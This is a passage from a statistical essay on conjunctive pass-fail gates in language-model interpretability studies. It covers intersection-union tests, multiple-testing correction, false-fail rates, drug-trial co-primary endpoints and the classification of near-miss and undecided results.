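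Statisticians have a more formal version of this argument. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considered a buyer deciding whether to accept a product that must meet several standards. His example was upholstery fabric, for which an American specification set minimum values for strength, wear resistance, colour fastness and other properties, along with a flammability test. Fabric that fails the flammability test is unacceptable even if it is twice as strong as required.

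Berger's solution was to test each standard separately and accept a fabric only if it passes every test. This is called the intersection-union test, and Thompson, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Familial inference*, credit his 1982 paper with introducing it.

Let θ stand for the true properties of the fabric, and let Θ*ᵢ* be the set of possibilities in which it fails standard *i*. The buyer's null hypothesis, the one the evidence has to overcome, is

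H₀: θ lies in Θ₁ ∪ Θ₂ ∪ … ∪ Θ*ₖ*

The null hypothesis is that the fabric fails at least one standard, and the alternative is that it meets all of them. The buyer tests each standard at level α, meaning that if the fabric truly fails standard *i*, the test for that standard passes it with probability at most α.

The joint test then has level α as well. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose H₀ is true. Then there is at least one standard that the fabric truly fails. Call it *j*.
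2. The joint test can accept the fabric only if test *j* passes it, so P(all tests pass) ≤ P(test *j* passes).
3. Because the fabric truly fails standard *j*, P(test *j* passes) ≤ α. Therefore P(all tests pass) ≤ α.

The proof doesn't assume that the tests are independent, which is useful in interpretability, where several criteria are often tested on the same prompts and model.

The joint *p*-value follows directly. Test *i* passes at level α when its *p*-value, *pᵢ*, is no greater than α. All of them pass exactly when the largest does, so

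*p*_joint = max(*p₁*, *p₂*, …, *pₖ*)

Five results at 0.0001 and one at 0.20 give a joint *p*-value of 0.20.

Pooling the six results would give credit for the five excellent ones, but it would not test whether all six effects exist. A common way to combine independent results is to add their *z*-scores (each effect divided by its standard error) and divide by the square root of their number. Five *z*-scores of 4 and one of 0 give 20/√6, or about 8.2. This is overwhelming evidence that at least one of the six effects exists, but no evidence that the sixth does. For the claim that all six exist, the joint one-sided *p*-value is 0.5.

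The opposite rule, which announces a success if any one test passes, has a similar name, the union-intersection test. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger corrected readers who had mixed up the two. When one pass is enough, each extra test adds another chance of a false success. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one pass is 46%, so each test needs a stricter level. Extra tests don't add to this risk when every test must pass, so each can stay at 5%.

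The joint test comes closest to its permitted error rate when the fabric barely fails one standard and easily meets all the others. Berger proved this under fairly mild conditions. The formality gate is a similar case, because the strongest rival there is an explanation that satisfies every criterion but one. If the fabric truly falls just short of two standards and the two tests are independent, the chance that it passes both at the 5% level is only 0.25%. Thompson and colleagues accordingly describe these tests as generally conservative. The rule also reduces what Hunter, Miratrix and Porter (2023), in *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)*, call complete power, the probability of detecting the effect on every outcome.

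Berger used a 1952 theorem by Lehmann to show that, under more restrictive conditions, no rule that protects the buyer equally well accepts good fabric more often than the all-or-nothing rule. This result covers only rules with one sensible property: if they accept some set of measurements, they also accept any set that is at least as good in every respect. When those restrictive conditions don't hold, a better rule can exist, and Thompson and colleagues point to an example in Berger and Hsu's *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (1996).

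The guarantee covers only the listed criteria, which is an important limit for interpretability. It gives no protection when a claim truly meets every criterion but is still false, for example because a rival explanation that nobody considered is correct.

It also assumes that every part is a proper test at level α, which the formality gate is not, because it passes a criterion whenever the measured value reaches the threshold. If the true lead over the sentence-length direction were just under 10 points, the measured lead would still reach 10 nearly half the time, so the gate's worst-case error rate would be close to 50%. To bring it down to 5%, the researchers would have to require a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound of at least 10, a much harder condition to meet.

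### Twelve requirements for each of 36 candidates

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, used the intersection-union test to assess whether a language model represents an operation such as "go to the next item" in a form that carries over from one set of symbols to another. The study used three sets of 16 symbols (the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings) and three operations (next, previous and mirror image).

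For the combination that eventually passed, the intervention worked like this:

1. Ask the model for the item before 3 and, separately, for the item after 3. Subtract the activations of the second run from those of the first.
2. Ask for the letter after i. The correct answer is j.
3. Add the difference from step 1 to the activations during step 2. If it carries the change of operation, the model should move away from j and towards h, the letter before i.

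In the numbering from 0 to 15, the letter i is number 8, five places after 3, so carrying over the answer for 3 would not produce the right letter. Shan repeated the procedure for each starting symbol and in both directions between the two sets, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters.

Two ways of wording the prompt, three pairs of symbol sets and six changes of operation made 36 candidates. Shan measured four things for each candidate:

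- how far the intervention moved the model from the old answer towards the new one;
- recovery, which expresses this movement as a fraction of the full difference between the two prompts;
- the lead in recovery over the average of 32 random directions of equal length;
- the lead in recovery over a difference taken from the wrong change of operation.

Shan calculated four measures for each direction of transfer and for both combined, which gives 12 components. These overlap considerably. The combined figures average the two directions, so they could hardly fail if both directions passed. The first two measures also largely track each other. The last two rule out the rival explanations that any push of the same size would work and that any difference between operations would work.

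Each of the 12 components had its own *p*-value. If the intervention had no systematic effect, each symbol's result would be as likely to be negative as positive. The signs of the 16 symbols can be assigned in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways, and the *p*-value is the share of these that give a total at least as large as the real one. For the winning candidate, ten components had the smallest possible *p*-value, 1 in 65,536. The weakest had 13 in 65,536, or 0.000198. The joint *p*-value is the largest of the 12, so it was also 0.000198.

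The weakest component was the lead over the wrong operation in one of the two directions. The wrong operation produced an average recovery of about 0.29, compared with 0.55 for the right one, so roughly half of the effect isn't specific to the operation. The rule required only a positive lead, so the result rules out the explanation that the effect is entirely generic, even though a large share of it is.

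### The correction across candidates

Shan didn't have to correct for the 12 components, because a candidate had to pass all of them. Shan did correct for the 36 candidates, because a success for any one of them would have been reportable. The Holm correction ranks the candidates by joint *p*-value, multiplies the smallest by 36, the next by 35, and so on. If a product is smaller than the adjusted value before it, the candidate gets that earlier value. A candidate passes this step if its adjusted value is at most 0.05.

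The whole procedure ran twice, first on a construction split and then on a separate confirmation split that stayed inaccessible until Shan had finalized the construction results. The final claim required a pass on both. In confirmation, only six candidates qualified for measurement. For the other 30, the model answered too few of the ordinary questions correctly, and they stayed in the family with a *p*-value of 1.

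| Wording | Symbol sets | Change of operation | Joint *p* | Multiplier | Adjusted *p* | Passed construction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relational | numbers, letters | next to previous | 0.000183 | 36 | 0.0066 | no |
| transparent | numbers, letters | next to previous | 0.000198 | 35 | 0.0069 | yes |
| relational | binary, numbers | next to mirror | 0.000488 | 34 | 0.0166 | no |
| transparent | numbers, letters | previous to next | 0.00293 | 33 | 0.0967 | yes |
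| relational | binary, numbers | mirror to next | 0.0107 | 32 | 0.344 | yes |
| relational | numbers, letters | previous to next | 0.0678 | 31 | 1 | no |

Only the candidate in the second row passed both splits. The candidate in the first row had a slightly smaller *p*-value in confirmation, but that could not make up for not passing construction.

Shan later repeated the winning test with different intervention software and obtained the same 12 effects, intervals and *p*-values. A fault in either package is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The repeat adds no new sample of the model's behaviour, though, and Shan doesn't present it as one.

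### Why 0.00293 was not enough

The near-miss is the candidate in the fourth row, which is the exact reverse of the winner, with the same wording and symbols. It had passed construction, and its joint *p*-value of 0.00293 means that all 12 components had *p*-values no higher than that. It would have passed easily if considered alone, but it failed because its *p*-value was nearly twice the Holm limit at its rank, which was 0.05/33, or about 0.0015.

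This candidate had beaten the random directions and the wrong operation, and no rival explanation matched it as sentence length had matched *v*. It failed because a result this good is less surprising when many candidates might have produced it. If the remaining 33 candidates all had no real effect, the chance that at least one would reach 0.00293 is at most 33 × 0.00293, which is the adjusted value of 0.0967.

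The multiplier of 33 is debatable, however, because thirty of the candidates never reached the causal test and so could not have produced a small *p*-value. If Shan had defined the family as the six measured candidates, the multiplier would have been 3 and the adjusted value 0.0088. Shan could also reasonably have counted only the five candidates that had passed construction, since no others could succeed overall. The multiplier would then have been 4 and the adjusted value 0.0117, and the mirror-to-next candidate would also have met the limit, at 0.032.

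Shan could have defended either choice in advance, as long as selecting the smaller family didn't favour chance results in confirmation. But the frozen rule covered all 36. Switching to a smaller family after seeing 0.0967 would have given the candidate a second chance to pass, which the error rate doesn't account for.

Besides the adjusted *p*-value requirement, a candidate needed a positive lower 95% confidence bound on all 12 components and had to pass four checks in which the intervention should change nothing. The near-miss passed those checks, since every such effect in the confirmation data was exactly zero. Whether it met the confidence-bound requirement is less certain, because Shan's tables give the bounds only for the winner. Its one-sided *p*-values were all at or below 0.00293, so its bounds would usually be positive too. However, Shan computed the bounds by resampling the symbols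 and the *p*-values by flipping signs, and the two methods can disagree with so few symbols. The published figures therefore show only that the near-miss failed after the Holm correction.

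## How often does a conjunctive gate reject a true claim?

The proof behind the intersection-union test limits the rate of false passes but not the rate of false fails. A gate's false-fail rate depends on how likely a true claim is to meet each criterion, how many criteria there are, and whether they tend to fail together. The pass rates in the first four parts below are calculated from assumed values, except where a named study supplies them.

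### Six criteria and twelve

Suppose that the claim about *v* is true and that it has a 90% chance of meeting each of the six criteria. If the six outcomes are independent, then

P(all six met) = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

P(exactly one missed) = 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.35

In the remaining 11% of cases, the claim misses two or more criteria. The gate therefore rejects this true claim 47% of the time, and in about three quarters of those rejections the claim misses only one criterion.

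With twelve criteria, the chance that a true claim meets all of them falls to 28%. It is more likely to fail exactly one, which has a 38% chance.

For a true claim to have an 80% chance of passing all six criteria, the pass rate for each must be 0.8^(1/6), or about 96%. With twelve criteria, each pass rate must be about 98%.

Real criteria won't all have the same pass rate. *Power and sample size for clinical trials* (2005), a study of drug trials that must succeed on several measures, states the general result that the joint test is never more likely to succeed than the least likely of its parts. If five criteria each have a 99% pass rate, a sixth has a 60% pass rate, and all are independent, the chance of passing all six is 57%. Raising the five to 100% would increase that chance only to 60%.

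### How much more data a gate needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Power rises with the amount of data, so researchers can collect more data to recover some of the power lost to a conjunctive gate.

Take one criterion that a one-sided test at the 2.5% level decides, which is the usual standard in drug trials. Let δ be the true effect, σ the standard deviation of a single observation, and *n* the number of observations. Under a normal approximation, the test statistic averages δ√*n*/σ with a standard deviation of 1, and the test succeeds if the statistic exceeds 1.96. For the chance of success to equal some target, the average has to lie above 1.96 by *z*, the normal quantile for that target. Solving for *n* gives

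*n* = (σ/δ)² × (1.96 + *z*)²

If all the criteria have the same δ and σ and are independent, only *z* changes with their number:

| Criteria | Power needed on each for 80% overall | *z* | (1.96 + *z*)² | Data relative to one criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.84 | 7.8 | 1 |
| 6 | 96.3% | 1.79 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 98.2% | 2.09 | 16.4 | 2.1 |

If 400 prompts give 80% power on one criterion, about 720 give 80% on all six. That increase is manageable, especially since the same prompts can serve several criteria and adding prompts costs much less than enrolling patients. It is a serious mistake to plan the sample for one criterion and then add five more, because with 80% power on each, a true claim passes all six only 26% of the time.

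If the doubtful criterion is the one tested on the second model, though, the uncertainty may come from the researchers' choice of model, and more prompts won't reduce it.

### Criteria that fail together

Assuming that the criteria are independent probably overstates how often the formality gate rejects a true claim. Three of the criteria (effect size, the random-direction control and the wrong-concept control) depend on the same measured rise in formal replies, so if the test prompts respond weakly to *v*, all three margins shrink together. A true claim therefore fails in fewer runs than it would if the criteria were independent, but it misses more criteria in each failed run.

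If the six criteria are perfectly correlated, they are all met or all missed, and the gate passes 90% of the time. Between independence and perfect correlation, the pass rate depends on the joint distribution. The table assumes that the measured values are jointly normal, with the same correlation between every pair, and that each criterion still has a 90% pass rate.

| Correlation | All six met | All twelve met |
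|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 78% | 72% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, requiring every test to succeed loses a sizeable amount of power. *Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021) reports a similar pattern in a simulation. Four tests with individual power between about 0.70 and 0.81 all succeeded 64% of the time when their correlation was 0.9. When the correlation was 0.09 and individual power was nearly the same, all four succeeded 35% of the time.

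Meeting one criterion can also make another harder to meet. Stronger steering raises the share of formal replies but damages factual accuracy, so a run that easily meets the effect-size criterion may fail on side effects. The pass rate can then be lower than it would be if the criteria were independent. With six criteria at 90% each, it can be as low as 40%, which happens if no two misses ever coincide. With twelve, it can be zero, because twelve 10% chances of a miss are enough to cover every case.

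The number of criteria alone is a poor guide to the false-fail rate. Shan's 12 components on two data splits make 24 conditions. If these were independent and each passed 90% of true claims, only 8% of true claims would pass all 24. Because Shan's components overlap, the actual share should be a good deal higher.

Highly correlated criteria are not necessarily redundant. The random-direction and wrong-concept controls share much of their noise because both subtract a value from the same measured rise, but they exclude different rival explanations. Adding criteria like these makes the gate stricter against false claims while causing fairly few extra rejections of true ones.

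### A true effect at its threshold

All of this assumes that each pass rate can be raised by collecting more data. That fails when the true value lies exactly at the threshold. Where a criterion compares the measured value with a threshold, as in the formality gate,

P(criterion met) = Φ((true value − threshold) / standard error)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the true value equals the threshold, the numerator is zero and the probability is Φ(0), or one half. A larger sample makes the standard error smaller, which packs the measurements more tightly around the threshold, but half of them still fall below it. Six independent criteria in this position would all be met once in 64 attempts.

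When the true value is slightly above the threshold, more data raises the chance of meeting the criterion, but slowly. Suppose that *v* makes 66% of replies formal and the sentence-length direction 54%, a true lead of 12 points where the gate requires 10. With 400 prompts, and treating the two sets of replies as independent, the standard error of the lead is about 3.4 points, so the criterion is met 72% of the time. Reaching the 96% needed for a six-part gate would take about 3,800 prompts.

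The distance between the expected effect and the threshold therefore matters more than the number of criteria. Going from one criterion to six requires 1.8 times the data, while halving the distance requires four times the data. If a researcher sets a threshold at the value seen in a pilot, the criterion has at best a 50% chance of being met. The chance is often lower, because the pilot value usually comes from the layer and strength that showed the largest effect, and such values tend to shrink on new data.

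If the one-sided 97.5% lower confidence bound had to reach the threshold, a true effect exactly at the threshold would pass 2.5% of the time instead of half the time.

### What drug regulators do about the loss

Clinical trials have had this problem for decades. Some diseases have several features so important that a drug must improve all of them to count as effective, and the measures of these features are called co-primary endpoints. For example, a trial of an acute migraine treatment can require both that more patients are free of pain after two hours and that more are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light.

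*Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance to drug companies, shows how requiring success on every endpoint lowers a trial's power. If a trial has 80% power on each of two independent endpoints, its power on both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so it fails to support an effective drug 36% of the time. The agency recommends a larger trial with about 90% power on each endpoint, which gives 81% on both. It also advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints, unless the extra ones are clinically very important.

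Drug companies have asked for more relief than this. *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints* (Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues, 2007) reports the work of an expert team sponsored by the American industry's trade association. For three endpoints with a correlation of 0.2 and 80% power on each, the team calculated an overall power of 55%. Restoring it to 80% took 146 patients per group instead of 100. For independent endpoints, the team's sample-size multipliers are 1.62 for four endpoints and 1.96 for nine. The multiplier of 1.8 derived above for six endpoints falls between them.

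They preferred to have fewer co-primary endpoints, ideally one. The others could become secondary, perhaps with a requirement that each show at least a trend in the right direction. Where several co-primary endpoints had to stay, they proposed raising the significance level for each from 2.5% to between about 3% and 10%, depending on the number of endpoints and their correlation.

The FDA's 2022 guidance rejects that last proposal. It calls raising the error rate for each endpoint "not acceptable" because this may make it impossible to interpret the effect on each feature of the disease. The agency thus accepts that a strict rule reduces power, but expects companies to compensate by enrolling more patients or testing fewer endpoints.

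Offen and colleagues' argument for relaxing the tests is weaker in interpretability than in medicine. They note that the intersection-union test guards against a worst case in which a drug has no effect on one endpoint and an unusually large effect on the rest, which they consider unrealistic for most drugs. For the formality direction, however, the rival explanation based on sentence length is close to that worst case.

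Their report also gives a medical example of this kind. Men with an enlarged prostate fill in a symptom questionnaire, and regulators have required trials to show better urine flow as well. A sleeping pill could improve the questionnaire score without treating the prostate, because the men would get up less often at night. Offen and colleagues accept the concern but argue that, for well-understood classes of drug, one dedicated study could settle it so that each trial wouldn't have to. Interpretability studies have the same option if the method for finding *v* has already been shown to separate formality from sentence length in the model under study, but few methods have that kind of record yet.

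### How much interpretability results vary

The calculations so far treat the test prompts as the main source of noise. Interpretability measurements also vary with the wording of the prompts, the ablation method and the choice of score, and several recent studies have measured this variation. Most of them examine circuits, the parts of a network that researchers think produce a behaviour, usually described as a list of connections between components.

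Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly searched for circuits in three small language models on three simple tasks, such as choosing a singular or plural verb. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561 when they resampled the data 100 times and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

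Changing the method could have a much larger effect. In one of the models, on a task about comparing years, six of the seven search configurations they tried gave circuits with error rates of 0.19 or 0.20. Yet the overlap of those six circuits with a reference circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. A criterion based on the error rate would give nearly the same verdict for all six, but the verdict could easily change from pass to fail if the criterion required a particular set of connections.

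Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but their own average was only 0.561. A gate that included the 0.8 minimum would presumably reject many circuits found with current methods, including some that reproduce the model's behaviour reasonably well. Whether these would be false fails depends on the claim, because stable connections are needed to show that particular connections produce the behaviour, but not to show that some small circuit suffices.

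More data and better methods can reduce some of this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, introduce a way of scoring connections that finds circuits that overlap under resampling at least about as much as those from the leading method, and often more. They also find real differences between circuits, not just noise. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, used different circuits for the same verb task depending on the sentence template. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group barely overlapped with those from the other. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for that task, which may be one reason paraphrasing appears to have a milder effect in their results.

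Differences between templates could make a claim fail a gate's held-out criterion even if the claim is true of the templates it came from. Testing more prompts would only confirm the failure. The sensible response is to narrow the claim, or to build the circuit from a broader set of templates from the start.

Wu and colleagues consider another kind of variation largely harmless, in which a circuit that is faithful on average scores very badly on individual prompts. The usual score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it can become extreme when the full model's effect is small, as Xun's release rate did when its denominator was close to zero. A gate that set a limit for every prompt would therefore produce false fails.

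Steering results vary too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares seven types of training prompt, each of which produced a vector pointing in a different direction. The average effect was positive for all seven, but individual effects varied widely. The same results could therefore pass a criterion on the average effect and fail one applied to every case. The study attributes the unreliability mainly to how the model represents a given behaviour. If that is right, rewriting the training prompts wouldn't turn a failure into a pass.

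Changing the random seed affected the results less in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), which splits steering vectors into simpler components. The second seed gave broadly similar concepts but a different number of components. The main result, that the components beat the original vector on a concept score, held in every combination of model and layer. The study would have failed a gate that required both seeds to produce the same list of components, but passed one that required only that the components beat the original vector with both seeds.

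### When the analyst's choices decide the verdict

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven analysis choices together, taking each option from a published implementation. The preregistered study covered one task in GPT-2 small, identifying which of two people named in a sentence receives something. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

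Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, placed the behaviour in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, but when Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed.

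The choice of score mattered most. Fixing it lowered the disagreement to 59.4%, while fixing the ablation method lowered it only to 70.1%. Fixing the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, left it at 73.1%. This is compatible with the large effect of resampling in Méloux and colleagues' results, because many of a circuit's connections can change while the circuit still lies mostly in the early layers.

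The combinations that produced no circuit are at least as relevant to gates. Mahale accepted a circuit only if it reached a threshold defined relative to the chosen score. Comprehensiveness measures how much the behaviour suffers without the circuit, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone. On the same model and task, 0.3% of combinations produced no acceptable circuit under comprehensiveness, compared with 77.9% under sufficiency. A researcher who fixed the rule in advance would almost always have found a circuit using comprehensiveness, but usually not using sufficiency. The study is a single-author preprint on one old model, so the percentages may not hold for other models.

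Freezing the rule stops researchers from choosing the option that passes, but the frozen option may still be unrepresentative. In the earlier example, the true lead was 12 points and the threshold was 10. Suppose that 12 is the average over all defensible ways of running the test, and that the lead varies between them with a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure). A study that freezes one of them at random meets the criterion 65% of the time with 400 prompts and 68% with 3,800. Even with unlimited prompts it would pass only 69% of the time, a false-fail rate of 31%.

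Averaging over several settings works better. If the frozen rule scores the mean lead across ten independently chosen settings, the ceiling rises from 69% to 94%. This takes more computation but doesn't lower the threshold. Another approach is to make the method itself less sensitive. *Certified Circuits* (2026) attempts this by seeking guarantees that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the data used to find it.

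### Has anyone measured false fails directly?

No known study measures how often conjunctive gates in interpretability reject true claims, although one may exist. Mahale's figures come closest, but they count disagreements between analyses. Nobody knows which of the competing statements is right, so we can't tell how many of the failed searches missed something real.

Directly measuring how often a gate rejects true claims requires cases where the truth is known. In the study of null controls, the pair of criteria accepted all 24 simplifications known to be correct, but with so few cases, that is compatible with a false-fail rate of up to about 12%. The study also used simulated physical systems, not language models.

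Researchers could measure a gate's false-fail rate by planting a mechanism in a language model during training, running the complete gate on it repeatedly with new prompts and settings, and counting the failures. If the true rate were near the 47% calculated for six independent criteria, about 100 runs would estimate it to within 10 percentage points.

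## How can a near-miss be told from a clear failure?

A near-miss is a failed gate where few criteria failed, or where the failing criteria missed by margins that are small relative to their uncertainty. A result can meet one condition without the other, and researchers use the word for at least four kinds of result. The wrong-concept control from the formality gate illustrates all four. To pass it, the effect of *v* must exceed that of the sentence-length direction by at least 10 points. The leads below are invented.

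- *One criterion failed out of many.* The direction *v* meets the other five criteria, but the sentence-length direction produces 12 points more formal replies than *v* does. The lead is −12 and the margin is −22. Only the count of failures is small.
- *An estimate just below its threshold.* The lead is 8, as in the original example.
- *An estimate above its threshold whose interval crosses it.* The lead is 12, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 19. This passes the formality gate, which uses only the measured value, but it fails a gate that requires the lower end of the interval to reach 10.
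- *A result that fails only after correction for multiple tests.* The researchers try ten layers, and at one of them the test that the lead exceeds 10 gives *p* = 0.02. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by the number of tests, which gives 0.2. Shan's near-miss, with a joint *p*-value of 0.00293, failed for the same reason.

### Dividing the margin by its standard error

A margin of −2 points means little until we know how much the measurement would vary on new prompts. The usual remedy is to divide one by the other:

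*z* = (measured value − threshold) / standard error

In the original example, 66% of replies were formal under *v* and 58% under the sentence-length direction, with 400 prompts each. If the two sets of replies are independent, the standard error of the lead is

√(0.66 × 0.34/400 + 0.58 × 0.42/400) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 points, so *z* is about −0.6. If the true lead were exactly 10, the researchers would measure 8 or less 28% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error would be 0.7 points and *z* about −2.9, and the same 2-point shortfall would be a clear failure to reach 10.

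The same check applies to passes. The second-model criterion had a margin of +3. If the researchers used 400 prompts there too, *z* is about 0.9, so this pass is nearly as uncertain as the miss, but the gate scores the pass as 1 and the miss as 0.

Some preregistrations define a near-miss only by how far a result falls short of the threshold. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), an interpretability study of sign errors in mathematics, has four possible verdicts (confirmed, near-miss, miss and not scored), and its frozen plan sets how close a result must be to count as a near-miss. One arm of a test scored 92.2% against a threshold of 95%, and the researchers disclose this as a narrow miss.

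*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on current Australian clinical policy, has a similar score and the same bar but uses an interval. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 of 137 items right, or 92.7%. The interval, 87.1% to 96.0%, includes the 95% bar, so the verdict is "undecided". At the same score, the whole interval would fall below the bar with about 350 items. A fixed distance from the bar is easier to apply, but it gives a score the same label whether it comes from 137 items or 10,000.

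The interval covers only sampling error. In *AusClinBench*, two answer-key mistakes among the items marked correct would put the whole interval below 95% and change the verdict to a failure. The leader also has the highest of 28 noisy scores, so its score is more likely than the others to be high by luck. Xun's check, which shifts a guard by 0.01 either way, addresses the somewhat arbitrary choice of cut-off, which no standard error includes.

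### Missing a threshold and showing an absence

The measured lead of 8 points has a 95% interval from about 1 to 15. The lead misses the threshold, but it is still fairly good evidence that *v* does better than the sentence-length direction, because the interval excludes zero. Reporting this failure as "no difference between *v* and sentence length" would misstate the result.

Even an interval that includes zero doesn't show that an effect is absent. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical inference, gives the example of a result with *p* = 0.30, which may only mean that the study was too small. To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers first have to specify the smallest effect that would matter, known as the smallest effect size of interest. They should choose and justify it before they see the data.

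They can then run an equivalence test. The most common version is the two one-sided tests procedure, which *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) credits to Schuirmann. Let μ be the true effect and Δ the smallest effect of interest. The two null hypotheses are

μ ≤ −Δ and μ ≥ Δ

and the researchers conclude that the effect is negligible only if they reject both. This is an intersection-union test with two parts, so the joint *p*-value is the larger of the two. At the 5% level, it succeeds exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the band from −Δ to Δ. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail.

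Suppose the researchers decide that a lead of less than 3 points is negligible, and they measure a lead of 1 point. With 400 prompts, the 90% interval is −4.5 to 6.5, which extends beyond the negligible range of −3 to 3, so they have shown neither a difference nor its absence. With 4,000 prompts, the interval is −0.7 to 2.7, which lies within that range, so they can call the two directions equivalent for this purpose.

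The meaning of the conclusion depends on the choice of Δ. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares a small neural-network probe with a linear one across ten models and sets Δ to 0.03 on a correlation score, twice the tolerance measured among the best three layers. This makes Δ less arbitrary, but it ties Δ to variation between layers and leaves open whether a difference of 0.03 would matter.

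One can also work backwards and find the smallest band that contains the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as graders, does this for each preregistered null. One effect was −0.088 standard deviations, and its interval fitted within ±0.174. The paper calls such figures exclusion bounds, meaning that the data rule out effects at least this large. It doesn't claim equivalence, because the band comes from the data rather than a prior judgement. In one replication the bound was ±0.427, which the paper says readers should treat as inconclusive.

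The minimum detectable effect is the true effect that a design would detect with 80% power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With 400 prompts, the minimum detectable lead for *v* is about 9.5 points, so a non-significant result from this design is only weak evidence against a true lead of 5 points.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses intervals to distinguish a small or absent effect from an inconclusive result in a model's internals. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on narrow bad behaviour to misbehave more broadly. For one probe, the interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335. The researchers concluded that any selectivity was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations and called this a "bounded absence". In another test,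 they had set both the bar for a large effect and the equivalence bound at 47.3 nats, a unit of log-probability. The interval was too wide for them to claim either an effect of that size or its absence.

### Met, not met or undecided

A three-way verdict puts this reasoning into the rule itself. For a criterion with a minimum, the simplest version is:

- *met* if the whole interval is at or above the threshold;
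- *not met* if the whole interval is below it;
- *undecided* if the interval crosses it.

A gate built this way passes if every criterion is met, fails if any criterion is clearly missed, and is otherwise undecided. On the original numbers, the wrong-concept control and the second model would both be undecided. Since no criterion was clearly missed, the formality gate would be undecided too. The researchers can't switch to this rule after seeing the data, but they could have committed to it at the start.

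Inconclusive verdicts can be common. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of preregistered studies around a longevity-tuned language model, graded claims by where an interval lay relative to a band. For one hypothesis, 6 claims held, 4 failed and 5 were inconclusive.

Shalev Merin's *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels results between the extremes "UNCLEAR". Part of the study concerns Ouro-1.4B, a language model that runs the same layers up to four times before it answers. The extra loops might act as hidden reasoning. On 200 school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy without written working rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four, a gain of 16.5 points. Merin then tested 500 variants with changed names and numbers, so the model could rely less on having seen the published problems. The preregistered bar was half the original gain, or 8.25 points. Accuracy on the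 variants rose from 2.8% to 9.2%, a gain of 6.4 points (interval 3.4 to 10.0).

This test measures answers, not activations, but it is a clear example of an undecided result. The interval excludes zero, so the loops help on the variants. It also includes the bar of 8.25 points, so they may or may not help half as much as on the originals. The estimate is about 1.1 standard errors below the bar. The bar is itself uncertain, because the interval for the original gain runs from 10.5 to 22.5 points, and half of that is about 5 to 11. On a larger set of 4,200 variants, the gain was only 4.0 points, which suggests that the true gain is below the bar.

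"UNCLEAR" has a second meaning in Merin's work on the model's internals. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered small two-step problems without writing the intermediate result. Merin replaced the activations at five positions between the first step and the answer with those from a partner problem, and counted how often the model then gave the partner's answer. Under the frozen rule, those positions count as holding something relevant if this happens in at least 10% of pairs and the interval excludes zero. The verdict is "not held" if the upper end of the interval is below 2%, and UNCLEAR in all other cases.

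The measured share was 8.1%, with an interval from 6.1% to 10.3%. More pairs would probably not change the UNCLEAR verdict. If the true share is 8%, a larger sample will narrow the interval around 8%, which is between the two bars. The label would then reflect a small effect, whereas in the loop experiment it reflected an imprecise measurement, and only the interval distinguishes the two cases.

An earlier test in the same project had this problem. Merin asked whether Ouro represents *a* + *b* while solving problems whose answer is *a* + *b* − *c*. A probe read *a* + *b* better than the best competing combination by 0.118, but the threshold was 0.15. The interval, 0.094 to 0.141, is entirely below the threshold, and the shortfall is about three standard errors. Merin labelled this result UNCLEAR and later called it a near-miss. Under the simple three-way rule, it is a clear failure to reach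 0.15 and clear evidence of a smaller effect.

### Twenty registered margins

*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* tests programs that language models write, not the models' internals. It is useful here because the preregistration required a table of margins, "so that a near miss is legible as a near miss". Panossian, the author, gave two OpenAI models the same five psychological theories in two formats, connected prose and labelled instructions, and tested whether the labels made the two models' programs behave more alike. The main measure was

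*M* = 2(*d*_prose − *d*_labelled) / (*d*_prose + *d*_labelled)

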